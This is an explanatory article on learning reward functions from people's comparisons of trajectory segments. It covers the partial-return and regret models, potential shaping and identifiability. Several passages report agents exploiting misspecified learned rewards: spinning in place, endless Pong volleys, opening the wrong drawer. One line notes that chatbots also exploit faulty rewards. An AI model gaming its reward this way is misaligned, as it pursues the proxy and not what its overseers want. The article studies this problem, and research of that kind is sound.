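# Learning preferences from trajectory comparisons when the annotator's context is hidden

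## Trajectories, comparisons and the standard way to learn from them

Preference-based reinforcement learning trains an artificial agent, such as a robot controller or a game-playing program, from people's judgements about which of two behaviours is better. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a designer specifies a reward, which is a number for every step the agent takes, and the agent learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. For many tasks, nobody can specify a good reward. Most people can tell a good backflip from a bad one, for example, but cannot define either in terms of joint angles. In the preference-based approach, they only have to watch pairs of short clips and pick the better clip in each pair, and a learning algorithm works out a reward from their picks.

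Two research groups independently introduced the idea of learning from trajectory comparisons in 2011, according to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023). The modern procedure comes from *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017), a joint project of OpenAI and DeepMind. Many writers now use the broader name reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), best known as a method for training chatbots.

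### A robot and two doors

A task with many steps is usually described as a Markov decision process (MDP), a model with states, actions, transition probabilities and rewards. For example, a robot might have to reach a room, the goal, through either of two doors. Its four states are the start, the top door, the bottom door and the goal. From the start it can go up, go down or wait. At a door it can go forward, go back or wait. The floor near the start is slippery, so "up" and "down" work nine times in ten and otherwise leave the robot where it was. Every other action always works. A step forward through a door earns a reward of +1 and every other step earns −1. The episode ends when the robot reaches the goal or after ten steps, whichever comes first. "Markov" means that the probabilities of what happens next depend only on the current state and action, not on how the robot reached that state.

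A policy is a rule that gives, for each state, the probability of taking each action. A trajectory is the sequence of states and actions in one whole episode. Suppose the policy chooses "up" or "down" with equal probability at the start and always goes forward at a door. It produces the trajectory "start, up, top door, forward, goal" with probability 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45, where 0.5 is the probability of choosing "up" and 0.9 is the probability that the wheels grip. In general, the probability of a trajectory is the probability of its first state multiplied by the policy's probability for each action and the environment's probability for each transition.

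The return of a trajectory is the sum of its rewards,

$$R(\tau) = \sum_{t} \gamma^{t}\, r(s_t, a_t),$$

where the discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. With γ = 1, which the example uses throughout, the trajectory above has return −1 + 1 = 0, and each slip takes off another 1. Reinforcement learning looks for the policy with the highest expected return. A robot that keeps trying "up" until it works and then goes forward can expect about −0.11, and a robot that does the same with "down" can expect exactly as much, so this reward gives no reason to choose one door over the other.

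A segment is a contiguous piece of a trajectory, which an annotator sees as a clip. The annotator is the person, or the program standing in for a person, that labels the clips. A segment's partial return is the sum of the rewards inside it.

### From two sums to a probability

Annotators do not always pick the clip with the higher partial return, so the learner needs a model of how their answers relate to the reward. Nearly everyone uses the Bradley-Terry model, which Bradley and Terry proposed in 1952 for ranking items from paired comparisons. Each item has a score, and the log-odds of preferring one item to another equal the difference between their scores. For segments σ₁ and σ₂ the score is the partial return times a constant β:

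$$P(\sigma_1 \succ \sigma_2) = \frac{1}{1 + \exp\left(-\beta\,[R(\sigma_1) - R(\sigma_2)]\right)}.$$

Chess ratings rest on the same idea, with the gap between two players' ratings giving the chance that one beats the other.

Suppose that in one clip the robot goes up to the top door and then through it, for a partial return of −1 + 1 = 0. In the other it waits twice, for a partial return of −2. With β = 1, the model gives a probability of 1/(1 + e⁻²), or about 0.88, that the annotator prefers the first clip. The noise parameter β sets how closely the annotator's answers follow the reward. The probability falls to 0.73 at β = 0.5 and to 0.5 at β = 0, and it approaches 1 as β becomes very large. Doubling β affects the answers in the same way as doubling every reward, which is why, as Kaufmann and colleagues note, comparisons alone cannot determine β. Most implementations set it to 1.

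This kind of noise fades as the gap between the clips grows. People also make mistakes that don't depend on the gap, so Christiano and colleagues assumed that the annotator answers at random 10% of the time. This lowers the 0.88 to 0.9 × 0.88 + 0.05 = 0.84 and caps the probability at 0.95 for any pair of clips. *Advances in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (Abdelkareem, Shehata and Karray, 2024) describes a benchmark whose simulated annotators can answer noisily, give extra weight to the end of a clip, or flip their answer by accident. The two leading methods tested on it did well with error-free answers and much worse when the answers were more random.

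The standard method also assumes that people judge a clip by its summed reward. An alternative is that they judge it by its regret, meaning how much reward its decisions lose compared with acting optimally.

### The standard procedure

Christiano and colleagues train two neural networks in parallel, one for the policy and one to estimate the reward of a single step.

At first, an untrained policy acts more or less at random in the environment, and the system cuts pairs of segments, or clips, from the resulting trajectories. In the 2017 experiments, each clip lasted one or two seconds. To choose which pairs to show a person, the system trained several copies of the reward network on different samples of the labels and selected the pairs on which the copies' predictions differed most. These differences were a crude measure of uncertainty, and on some tasks this method did worse than picking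 pairs at random.

The annotator then says which clip is better, that the two are equally good, or that they can't be compared. An "equal" answer counts as half a vote for each clip, and the system discards the pairs that can't be compared. Contractors needed three to five seconds for an average pair.

Next comes the fit. The algorithm looks for the per-step reward under which the recorded answers would have been most probable, a method that statisticians call maximum likelihood. Writing σᵢ⁺ for the preferred clip in the i-th pair and σᵢ⁻ for the other, and taking β = 1, it maximises

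$$\sum_i \log \frac{1}{1 + \exp\left(-[\hat R(\sigma_i^{+}) - \hat R(\sigma_i^{-})]\right)},$$

where R̂ is the sum of the estimated rewards over a clip. The effect of one label is easy to follow if each combination of state and action has its own adjustable number. When the current estimate gives the observed answer a probability P, a small step of the fit raises the reward of every step in the preferred clip by an amount proportional to 1 − P, and lowers every step in the other clip by the same amount. A surprising answer therefore moves the estimate a lot, and an expected one hardly moves it. Within a clip the credit or blame falls evenly on all the steps, good and bad alike, and the learner relies on other pairs to sort them out.

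Finally, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm trains the policy on the estimated reward as if it were the real one. The improved policy produces new trajectories, annotators compare clips from them, and the cycle repeats. *Beyond Pairwise Feedback* (2026) still uses this loop, alternating between a Bradley-Terry fit and policy training to teach a simulated robot arm, but with a vision-language model (an AI system that handles both images and text) in place of the annotator.

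The 2017 work was influential because it needed so few labels. On eight simulated robotics tasks, 700 comparisons trained agents that came close to those trained on the true reward. On seven Atari games the team used 5,500 human labels, with more mixed results. On a task with no existing reward function, 900 comparisons, collected in under an hour, taught a one-legged simulated robot to do backflips. Earlier researchers had asked people to judge whole trajectories. By using short clips, the team collected about a hundred times as many comparisons for less than ten times the human effort. Clips also worked much better than single frames, because a still image gives the annotator so little information. On most of the Atari games, human labels did about as well as simulated ones or slightly worse. Christiano and colleagues listed inconsistency between contractors labelling the same run among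 the possible reasons for the gap.

### How this differs from comparing single answers

Most current work on human feedback concerns chatbots, a simpler setting in which the annotator sees one prompt and two answers. Lambert (2025) explains in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that, unlike in ordinary reinforcement learning, the whole answer counts as one action with one reward, the episode ends there, and the answer has no influence on which prompt comes next. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) note in the survey *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that treating the prompts as independent makes the problem a contextual bandit, a decision problem in which each choice stands alone. One can also treat each word of an answer as a separate step, and long conversations arguably call for something similar, but the one-step view is the usual one. Much of the theory assumes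 it, and results proved for one-step choices do not automatically hold for trajectories.

A label covers many steps of a trajectory, but the policy has to choose them one at a time. Taranovic, Celik and colleagues (2026) point out in *PAWS* that the fit constrains only the sum over a segment, so many assignments of credit within it explain the same label equally well. Suppose the fit for the two-door robot gives "up" +1 and "forward" −1, the reverse of the truth, and correctly gives "wait" −1. The clip through the top door still sums to 0 and the waiting clip to −2, so the predicted probability is still 0.88 and the label fits just as well as before. Suppose also that no clip has shown "back", and that its estimate happens to be 0. The best policy under this reward alternates "up" and "back" until time runs out. Over the ten steps it collects at least 5 in fitted reward, where going through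 the door would have earned about 0, but its true return is −10.

One more comparison, between "up, back" and "up, forward", would expose the mistake, but the annotator can only make it once some policy has gone back from a door. Trajectories also differ from single answers in that the policy determines which states the annotator can see. A chatbot's answers also shift during training, but its prompts keep coming from the same dataset. When Christiano and colleagues collected all their labels at the start of training, the reward network captured only part of the true reward, because the agent later reached situations that the early clips had not covered. In the table-tennis game Pong, some agents trained this way learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, and played volleys that went on indefinitely.

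Collecting labels throughout training helps, but if the trained agent behaves well, that is only weak evidence that the learned reward is right. McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023), in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, showed that a reward learned alongside one policy may fail to train a new policy from scratch.

A fitted reward can predict held-out comparisons accurately and still train a bad policy. In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) fitted rewards to 52,326 simulated comparisons of trajectories on each of three robot tasks. On one task, where an arm has to reach a target, the fitted reward predicted 96.6% of unseen comparisons correctly. The policy trained on it folded the arm and spun, and succeeded 10% of the time, against 83% for a policy trained on the true reward. The fitted reward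 rated the spinning far above successful reaching, so the training algorithm was not at fault. The comparisons had never included behaviour like the spinning, and a small error at each step adds up to a large reward for it over a whole episode.

The same problem can occur even when the success rate rises. In *CriticHack*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated robot to open the middle one of several drawers, using a ready-made reward model that scores camera images. Success rose by 10.2 percentage points, but the share of attempts in which the robot failed by opening a different drawer rose by 10.9 points. Training on the simulator's own record of whether the task was complete raised success by 13.9 points and left wrong-drawer failures almost unchanged. The reward model had this effect because most failures look like failures and score low, while opening the wrong drawer looks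 like progress, so training moves the policy away from low-scoring failures and towards anything that scores better. On a physical robot, wrong-drawer failures rose from 8.3% to 24.2% of trials. The reward model was not fitted to comparisons made for this task, so the study is evidence about the effects of a wrong reward, whatever made it wrong.

Chatbots also exploit faulty rewards. As Lambert describes, their developers usually limit the damage with a penalty that keeps the trained model close to the competent model it started from. The agents of 2017 started from random behaviour, so there was no reason to keep them close to it.

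All of this assumes that all the labels come from a single reward function. But some annotators may want the robot to use the top door and others the bottom one, with no record in the data of who wanted which. Their wishes are then a hidden context, something that affects an annotator's answer but that the learner never receives.

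## What annotators judge when they compare two segments

When two annotators give opposite answers about the same pair of clips, they may want different things from the robot. They may also want the same thing but judge the clips by different standards, one adding up what the robot gained during the clip and the other asking whether it chose well. Because the learner has only the answers, telling these cases apart requires a model of how what a person wants leads to a choice between two segments. The human data described below fit the assumption that people compare regret better than the usual assumption that they compare partial returns.

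### How long a clip should be

Segments are a compromise between whole trajectories and single frames. Whole trajectories show all the consequences of each action, but they take a long time to watch, and the learner has to divide one answer among all the steps. The 2017 experiments showed that single frames give people too little information.

Christiano and colleagues examined how long annotators took to compare clips. People needed a while to work out what was happening in even a very short clip, and for longer clips the time they needed grew roughly in proportion to the length. The team aimed for the shortest clips in this proportional range, which were 1.5 seconds on the robot tasks (15 to 60 steps, depending on the task) and 1.7 seconds on the Atari games (25 steps). The learner gained more from each longer clip, but less per frame. In Qbert, where the player hops between blocks to change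 their colours, the agent trained on human labels never got past the first level, and the team suspected that short clips of the game were confusing.

The best clip length also depends on what the annotator is judging. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, tried lengths from 1 to 20 steps on 30 randomly generated grid tasks with simulated annotators. When the annotators judged by partial return, longer clips produced near-optimal policies more often. When they judged by regret, length made little difference. This is probably because the regret of a single step already includes the step's later effects, while partial return includes them only if the clip is long enough to show them. Longer clips also cover more situations, but they make it harder to work out which step led to the label.

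### Two ways to score a clip

Both models give each clip a score and use the Bradley-Terry formula to turn the difference between two scores into a probability. In the partial-return model, which the standard method uses, the score is R(σ), the sum of the clip's rewards.

The regret model needs two more quantities. V\*(s) is the return that an optimal policy can expect from state s. Q\*(s, a) is the expected return from taking action a in state s and acting optimally from then on. The gap between them is the cost of the action, and the regret of a segment is the sum of these costs:

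$$\text{regret}(\sigma) = \sum_{t} \left[V^*(s_t) - Q^*(s_t, a_t)\right].$$

A segment made up entirely of optimal actions has a regret of 0, and every mistake adds to it. The annotator tends to prefer the clip with less regret:

$$P(\sigma_1 \succ \sigma_2) = \frac{1}{1 + \exp\left(-[\text{regret}(\sigma_2) - \text{regret}(\sigma_1)]\right)}.$$

Early in an episode, when the ten-step limit hardly matters, the two-door robot's expected return under an optimal policy is +1 from either door and about −0.11 from the start. In the first clip, the robot tries to go up, slips, tries again and reaches the top door. In the second, it waits at the start for two steps. Both clips have a partial return of −2, so the partial-return model gives each clip a 0.5 probability of being preferred. But no action at the start is better than going up, so the first clip has a regret of 0. Each wait wastes one step,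 so the second clip has a regret of 2. The regret model therefore gives a probability of 1/(1 + e⁻²), or 0.88, that the annotator prefers the first clip.

The two models can also predict opposite preferences. In an example from Knox and colleagues, one clip shows a car speeding towards a brick wall and ends just before the crash. In the other, a car that was about to crash escapes with a scrape. The first clip has the higher partial return because the scrape lowers the second clip's reward, while the crash falls outside the first clip. Most people would presumably prefer the second.

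Regret ignores luck, so it doesn't penalize the robot in the first clip, which lost a step to the slippery floor but chose correctly both times. A third possibility is that people judge how much the robot's prospects changed, including through luck. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2025) calls this the change in expected return. It equals the partial return plus the value V\* of the clip's last state, minus the value of its first state. This is −2 + 1 + 0.11 = −0.89 for the clip with the slip and −2 for the waiting clip, which gives a probability of 0.75 that the annotator prefers the clip with the slip. The difference between this measure and regret matters most for gambles. Someone who judges by results will like a clip of a winning lottery ticket, while someone who judges by regret will dislike it because buying the ticket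 was a bad decision.

If every action has a certain outcome, luck plays no part and the formula for regret simplifies. Q\* is then the step's reward plus the value of the next state, so the values of the states in the middle of the clip cancel:

$$\text{regret}(\sigma) = V^*(s_{\text{first}}) - R(\sigma) - V^*(s_{\text{last}}).$$

The two models coincide if two such clips also start in the same state and both end in terminal states, where the episode is over and no more reward can follow. The first term is then the same for both clips and the last term is 0, so the difference in regret is exactly the difference in partial return. For example, one robot at the top door goes straight through and gets a partial return of 1 and a regret of 0. Another waits one step before going through and gets a partial return of 0 and a regret of 1. Both models give a probability of 0.73 that the annotator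 prefers the first robot.

Complete episodes that start from the same point and involve no chance events meet all three conditions. The choice of model matters when the learner cuts trajectories into segments or when chance affects what happens. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues point out that it matters little in most work on chatbots, because each answer is a one-step episode and both answers start from the same prompt.

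### What people did in a delivery game

Knox and colleagues compared the two models using people's preferences about a delivery game. A van moves one cell at a time on a ten-by-ten grid. Reaching the destination earns 50 and hitting a sheep loses 50, and either event ends the episode. Each move costs 1, or 2 on brick. A coin adds 1 and a roadblock takes 1 away. Participants recruited on Amazon Mechanical Turk learned these values as sums of money, drove the van themselves, and then each judged 40 to 50 pairs of three-step clips. The team excluded people who did badly on a comprehension test or who ever preferred hitting a sheep to avoiding one, which left 50 of the 143 participants and 1,812 preferences.

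Because the researchers had set the rewards themselves, they could check how well each model predicted the answers. They averaged the negative logarithm of the probability that a model gave to each actual answer, so a lower score is better. Partial return scored 0.62 and regret scored 0.57, compared with 0.69 for guessing at even odds. These scores correspond to geometric average probabilities of about 0.54 and 0.56 for the actual answers, against 0.50 for guessing. Regret is the better model, but neither predicts individual answers well. The researchers had chosen many of the pairs because the models disagree on them, so the gap may be different on ordinary clips.

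A more flexible model, with its own weight for each part of the regret formula, reduced the loss to 0.55. With the weight on partial return set to 1, the best fit gave the value of the last state a weight of 0.94 and the value of the first state a weight of −0.53. Exact regret would have weights of 1 and −1, and pure partial return would have 0 for both. So participants gave almost full weight to where the van ended up, but only about half to where it started. Assuming that a fixed share of answers were random, as Christiano and colleagues had, did not improve any of these models.

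The regret model also led to better policies, mainly when there were few preferences to learn from. The team split the data into training sets of different sizes and fitted a reward to each. Both models always produced near-optimal driving with about 180 or more preferences, but the regret model did so more often with roughly 20 to 90.

The partial-return model needed special data to do this well. On the first batch of 1,437 preferences, its policy scored −12.7 on a scale where random driving scores 0 and optimal driving scores 1. The regret model scored 0.999 on the same labels. The team then collected extra pairs to help the partial-return model, including clips in which the episode ends early, and it failed again when tested without those early endings. When all clips have the same length, adding a constant to the reward of every step changes no comparison of partial returns, but it can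 turn the penalty for driving into a reward, so that the best policy never arrives. Partial returns can also leave the right policy undetermined in other ways, even with unlimited comparisons. Knox and colleagues proved that regret-based answers always determine it.

These results come from one small game without chance events, played by people who had just learned its rewards. Judging regret also takes some expertise, because annotators need to know what good play looks like to tell how far a clip falls short of it. The regret model also makes learning harder, because a clip's regret depends on the optimal policy, which changes whenever the learner revises its reward estimate.

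### Mistaking advantage for reward

If people judge by regret, it may seem surprising that systems built on partial return work at all. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward*, offer an explanation. The usual fit looks for one number per step such that the sums over clips explain the answers. If the answers follow regret, the numbers it finds are estimates of the optimal advantage,

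$$A^*(s,a) = Q^*(s,a) - V^*(s),$$

which is the regret of a single step with the sign reversed. The system then trains a policy on these numbers as if they were rewards. For the two-door robot, the two quantities are quite different:

| State and action | True reward | Optimal advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Start: up or down | −1 | 0 |
| Start: wait | −1 | −1 |
| Door: forward | +1 | 0 |
| Door: wait | −1 | −1 |
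| Door: back | −1 | −2.11 |

If the advantages are exact, the mistake does not change which policies are best. In every state the best action scores 0 and all others score less, so the highest possible total is 0, and only a policy that always acts optimally reaches it. Training also becomes easier. The true reward is −1 for both going up and waiting, so the learner has to look ahead to tell them apart, while their advantages differ immediately. The advantage is a case of potential shaping, which adds a "potential" for the next state to the reward, subtracts the potential of the current state (here the potential is V\*), and leaves the optimal policies unchanged. In simulations on 100 small grid tasks, a standard algorithm learned faster from fitted advantages than from the true reward.

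Fitted advantages are only estimates, however, and comparisons between clips of equal length do not determine their overall level. Suppose the fit adds 2 to every number in the right-hand column. The predicted answers stay the same, but waiting now earns +1 a step. If these advantages are used as rewards, the best policy is to go to a door, wait there until the last moment and then go through. If the robot doesn't slip, it collects 12 in fitted reward and −8 in true reward.

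Knox and colleagues traced this kind of failure to loops, which are segments that begin and end in the same state. If some loop has a positive total, a policy without a time limit can repeat it forever. If all loops have negative totals, the policy will try to end the episode, even in tasks where it should keep going. The team made 1,080 training runs on 90 small grid tasks and compared policies trained on the fitted numbers as rewards with policies that took the highest-scoring action in each state. The two performed differently in only 75 runs, and the sign of the best loop's total predicted which would do better in 73 of them.

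One remedy is to extend clips past the end of an episode with extra steps whose reward is fixed at 0. This pushes the best score in each state towards 0, though not all the way. Another is to skip reinforcement learning and always take the highest-scoring action, which stays the same when a constant is added to the scores. But skipping reinforcement learning is only safe if people judge by regret. If they judge by partial return, the fitted scores are ordinary rewards, and going up and waiting would score the same for the two-door robot at the start. Treating the scores as rewards is less elegant but can work under either model.

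### Contrastive preference learning

*Contrastive Preference Learning* (Hejna, Rafailov and colleagues, 2023) presents a method designed for regret from the outset, which learns a policy directly from comparisons without fitting a reward.

They start from the regret model, in which a clip's score is the discounted sum of its advantages. They then assume that the optimal policy maximises reward plus a bonus for randomness, a standard variant known as maximum-entropy reinforcement learning. A constant α sets the size of the bonus. In this variant, earlier work had shown that the optimal policy and the advantage determine each other:

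$$\pi^*(a \mid s) = e^{A^*(s,a)/\alpha}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad A^*(s,a) = \alpha \log \pi^*(a \mid s).$$

The advantage here takes the bonus into account, so its values differ from those in the table above. The next step is to replace each advantage in the regret model with α log π. A clip's score becomes

$$S_\pi(\sigma) = \sum_t \gamma^t \alpha \log \pi(a_t \mid s_t),$$

which depends only on how likely the policy is to take the actions in the clip. Finally, the algorithm adjusts the policy to make the recorded answers as probable as possible, by minimising the average of

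$$-\log \frac{e^{S_\pi(\sigma^+)}}{e^{S_\pi(\sigma^+)} + e^{S_\pi(\sigma^-)}},$$

where σ⁺ is the preferred clip and σ⁻ the other.

When α and γ are both 1, the exponential of a clip's score is the product of its action probabilities. Suppose that at the start, the two-door robot's current policy chooses up with probability 0.4, down with probability 0.4 and waiting with probability 0.2. The clip with two attempts to go up gets 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16, and the clip with two waits gets 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04. The predicted probability that the annotator prefers the first clip is therefore 0.16/(0.16 + 0.04) = 0.8. If the annotator does prefer it, fitting the policy to that preference makes going up more likely and waiting less likely.

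The action probabilities in each state must add up to 1, so the method has no free constant that could make loops attractive. Hejna and colleagues proved that with unlimited comparisons from noisy regret-based annotators, the method recovers the optimal policy. With limited data, it still learns the optimal policy for some reward function, but not necessarily the right one. Many policies can fit the labels equally well. Some of them favour actions that are absent from the data, and in practice the method needs extra terms to discourage these policies.

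On MetaWorld, a set of simulated robot-arm tasks, the team first trained policies from camera images by imitation and then refined them with comparisons. The method matched a reinforcement learning approach while running 1.6 times as fast with about a quarter of the parameters. With more comparisons per clip, it beat the reinforcement learning baselines on five of six tasks. The method does not produce a separate reward function, which can be a drawback because a reward may carry over better than a policy when the environment's transitions change, as Knox and colleagues mention in their 2023 paper.

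### Asking people to answer differently

Researchers can try to get people to answer in the way the model assumes, instead of changing the model to suit people. Christiano and colleagues may have done this unintentionally in 2017. They told their contractors to choose the clip "in which better things happen" and to consider only events visible in the clip. For the Atari games, they added that it didn't matter how the agent had got into its situation. These instructions come close to describing partial return.

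Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested such influence directly by randomly assigning participants in the delivery game to different conditions. They taught every participant the same rewards and tried three kinds of intervention. In the first, the screen showed each clip's partial return or regret next to it. In the second, participants learned to calculate one of these quantities and practised using it, then either stayed in the same game or moved to a new one about a spaceship. In the third and mildest, only the question changed. The neutral wording was "Which path do you prefer?", while the partial return wording asked which path had better immediate outcomes and the regret wording asked which path reflected better decision-making.

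The table gives the percentage of answers that matched the intended model, first in the control group and then in the group the team tried to influence.

| Intervention | People per group | Partial return | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Show the quantity | 39–43 | 48.6 → 75.3 | 55.9 → 75.8 |
| Train, same game | 10 | 53.7 → 75.5 | 68.8 → 75.4 |
| Train, new game | 10 | 60.0 → 86.3 | 72.9 → 72.6 |
| Change the question | 9 | 54.8 → 65.2 | 69.9 → 68.7 |

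Without influence, people's answers were closer to regret than to partial return in all four experiments. This agrees with the 2022 results and left less room to push answers further towards regret. Showing people the quantity had the largest combined effect, but it requires the true reward, which nobody has in a real application. Changing the question requires nothing extra and moved answers towards partial return by about ten percentage points, but it had no clear effect for regret. In a version of the game with random tunnels, new questions did not significantly move answers towards the intended models, and one moved answers towards a model it was not meant to encourage.

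Most of the smaller experiments had only nine or ten people per group, and the significance tests treated every label as independent even though each person gave dozens. The large shifts towards partial return are still convincing, but the smaller shifts are less certain. Regret training may have failed in the new game because of fatigue, since those participants found it harder to focus than the ones trained on partial return. If so, the labels also depended on how tired the annotators were, which no one recorded.

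Closer agreement with the model usually led to better learned rewards, but training people in partial return for the same game made their answers fit the model much better and the resulting policies worse. The team attributed this to what partial returns leave undetermined. These participants also didn't fully accept the rule they had learned. They rated how often they agreed with it at 4.2 on average on a seven-point scale, compared with 6.3 for participants trained on regret.

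### One goal, two kinds of answer

The participants in these experiments had all learned the same rewards, but different instructions led them to give different answers. In an ordinary dataset, nobody knows which standard each annotator used.

Suppose two annotators both want the two-door robot to reach the room as quickly as possible. One clip shows it waiting at the top door for a step and then going through, for a partial return of 0 and a regret of 1. The other shows it trying to go up from the start, slipping and then reaching the door, for a partial return of −2 and a regret of 0. An annotator who judges by partial return prefers the first clip with probability 0.88, while one who judges by regret prefers it with probability 0.27. An equal mix of their answers favors the first clip about 57% of the time, which looks like near-indifference. A learner that groups annotators by what they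 want may put these two in different groups, even though they have the same reward function.

Comparing complete runs can help test whether annotators disagree because they have different rewards. If the floor were not slippery, complete runs from the start to the goal would meet all three conditions under which the models coincide, so people with the same reward would give the same answers whether they judged by partial return or by regret. If some annotators still consistently preferred runs through the top door and others preferred the bottom door, the difference between these two standards could not explain their disagreement. Disagreement that appears only on short clips is weaker evidence that people want different things, because a wrong assumption about what annotators are judging can also produce it.

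## What segment comparisons reveal about a single reward function

Suppose there is no hidden context, and one annotator with one reward function gives all the answers. In this section, the annotator follows the Bradley-Terry model exactly and, unless stated otherwise, judges segments by partial return. Even if the learner can ask every possible question any number of times, several reward functions may predict the same answers, and some of them lead to the wrong policy.

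### Identifying a reward up to a transformation

A quantity is identifiable if the distribution of the data determines it, so that unlimited data would reveal it. Reward functions rarely meet this standard, so Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023) use a looser one in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*. A source of data determines the reward "up to" a set of transformations if two reward functions produce the same data exactly when one of those transformations turns the first into the second. For example, an annotator who never makes mistakes would give the same answers if every reward doubled, so error-free answers cannot distinguish a reward function from its double.

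Whether an ambiguity matters depends on what the reward is for. If the learner only needs an optimal policy, the ambiguity does no harm when all the reward functions that fit the data have the same optimal policies, as they do when they differ only by doubling. *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems* (2026) applies the same two-step analysis to comparisons with four possible answers. The first step is to find all the rewards that predict the same answers, and the second is to work out which guarantees hold for all of them.

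The most important of these transformations is potential shaping. It assigns a number Φ(s), the potential, to every state, with 0 for terminal states, and changes the reward to

$$R'(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s),$$

where s′ is the next state. With γ = 1, it works like a deposit: the agent receives the potential of a state on entering it and pays it back on leaving. Along a segment with n steps, the payments in the middle cancel, which leaves

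$$R'(\sigma) = R(\sigma) + \gamma^{n}\,\Phi(s_n) - \Phi(s_0).$$

Ng, Harada and Russell proved in 1999 that shaping leaves the optimal policies unchanged, whatever the transition probabilities.

### Whole trajectories and short segments

A robot is in a corridor with three states: start, middle and end. It can walk or run each half of the corridor, and the episode finishes at the end. The reward for each half is −1 if the robot walks and −3 if it runs. The middle has a potential of 2 and the other two states have a potential of 0, with γ = 1.

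| Step | Original reward | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|
| Start to middle, walking | −1 | +1 |
| Start to middle, running | −3 | −1 |
| Middle to end, walking | −1 | −3 |
| Middle to end, running | −3 | −5 |

Under both rewards, the return is −2 for walking all the way, −6 for running all the way, and −4 for walking one half and running the other. Comparing whole trajectories therefore cannot distinguish the two rewards, but comparing segments can. If an annotator with β = 1 compares a clip of the robot running the first half with a clip of it walking the second half, they prefer the running clip with probability 0.12 under the original reward and 0.88 under the shaped one.

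Skalse and colleagues proved general versions of both observations for tasks with finitely many states and a known discount factor below 1. Noisy comparisons of whole trajectories determine the reward up to potential shaping that gives all starting states the same potential, and up to arbitrary changes on transitions the agent can never reach. The proof compares every trajectory with one reference trajectory. The log-odds of each comparison give the difference in return, so the learner knows every return up to a shared constant, and only this kind of shaping changes all returns by the same amount. If some episodes in the corridor began in the middle, comparing them with the others would distinguish the two rewards. *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) also states its identifiability result for whole trajectories in terms of differences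 between returns.

If the annotator reported each trajectory's numerical return instead of comparing trajectories, the shared constant would also be known. The starting potential would then have to be 0, but the potentials of later states would remain free.

Noisy comparisons of all possible segments determine much more. They fix the reward of every transition that can happen, and leave it open only for impossible ones, such as jumping from the start of the corridor straight to the end. The proof uses an odd question: does the annotator prefer a one-step clip or an empty clip, in which nothing happens? The empty clip has a partial return of 0, so if P is the probability of choosing the one-step clip, its reward is

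$$R(s,a,s') = \frac{1}{\beta}\log\frac{P}{1-P}.$$

With β = 1, a probability of 0.73 means a reward of 1. Nobody shows annotators empty clips, but comparing a clip with a copy that runs for one more step would serve the same purpose, since the extra step accounts for the whole difference in reward. Both comparisons require clips of different lengths, but in practice the two clips are usually the same length.

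### Clips of equal length

As in the delivery game, comparisons between clips of equal length cannot reveal a constant added to the reward of every step. The constant adds the same total to both clips, with or without discounting.

The constant does not change which policy is best if episodes never end. In a discounted task without terminal states, adding a constant to the reward is potential shaping with the same potential for every state. *Relative Value Learning* (2026) shows that adding (1 − γ)c to every reward adds c to the value of every state and leaves all advantages unchanged. The constant is also harmless if all episodes have the same length, because every return then changes by the same amount. But if the agent's behaviour affects when an episode ends, a constant can change which policy is best.

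*Parenting* (2019), which proposes a method for safe learning from human input, illustrates the problem with a task where the reward is 1 for reaching a goal, −1 for an irreversible side effect and 0 otherwise. Suppose a safe route to the goal takes six steps, a shortcut takes three but breaks a vase, and episodes stop after 20 steps. The table shows the return of three courses of action after a constant is added to the reward at every step.

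| Constant | Safe route | Shortcut | Wandering for 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| −0.5 | −2 | −1.5 | −10 |
| +0.5 | 4 | 1.5 | 10 |

With the constant at −0.5, the robot breaks the vase to save time. At +0.5, wandering earns more reward than either route. All three rows fit comparisons of equal-length clips equally well, so the annotator's answers don't determine what the robot does.

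Researchers have handled this in several ways. Christiano and colleagues removed variable-length episodes from their experiments. A simulated robot that fell over received a penalty and carried on, and the Atari agents got no signal when they lost a life or a game ended. They said they did this because the rules for ending an episode reveal information about the task, but Knox and colleagues suggest that the constant may partly explain why fixed-length episodes are so common in this field. *Reward Learning with Trees* (2022) instead forces all learned rewards to be negative in a landing task, where an episode that ends has usually gone well. This works, but the designer has to know that ending is good.

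Knox and colleagues add extra zero-reward steps after the end of an episode, which also determines the constant. A clip that ends early contains fewer ordinary steps than the clip it is compared with, so a constant added to each ordinary step no longer cancels. This remedy assumes that people give no value to the time after an episode. If finishing a delivery frees the van for another job, they may well value that time. Skalse and colleagues make the same assumption and also allow segments of every length, which is why their theorem has no free constant. They leave open exactly what remains undetermined when segment length is restricted.

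### Answers without noise

An annotator who always picks the clip with the higher partial return would give the learner less information than one who sometimes makes mistakes. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the learner can infer how far apart two clips' partial returns are from how often the annotator picks the clip with the lower one. If the annotator never makes mistakes, the learner finds out only which clip is better.

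Knox and colleagues show that the order alone may not be enough to find the optimal policy. In their first counterexample, an agent chooses between a safe action with reward 0 and a gamble that wins or loses with equal probability. Losing gives a reward of -10. The agent should gamble if winning gives 11, but not if it gives 9. In both cases an error-free annotator prefers the winning clip to the safe clip and the safe clip to the losing one, so the answers are identical.

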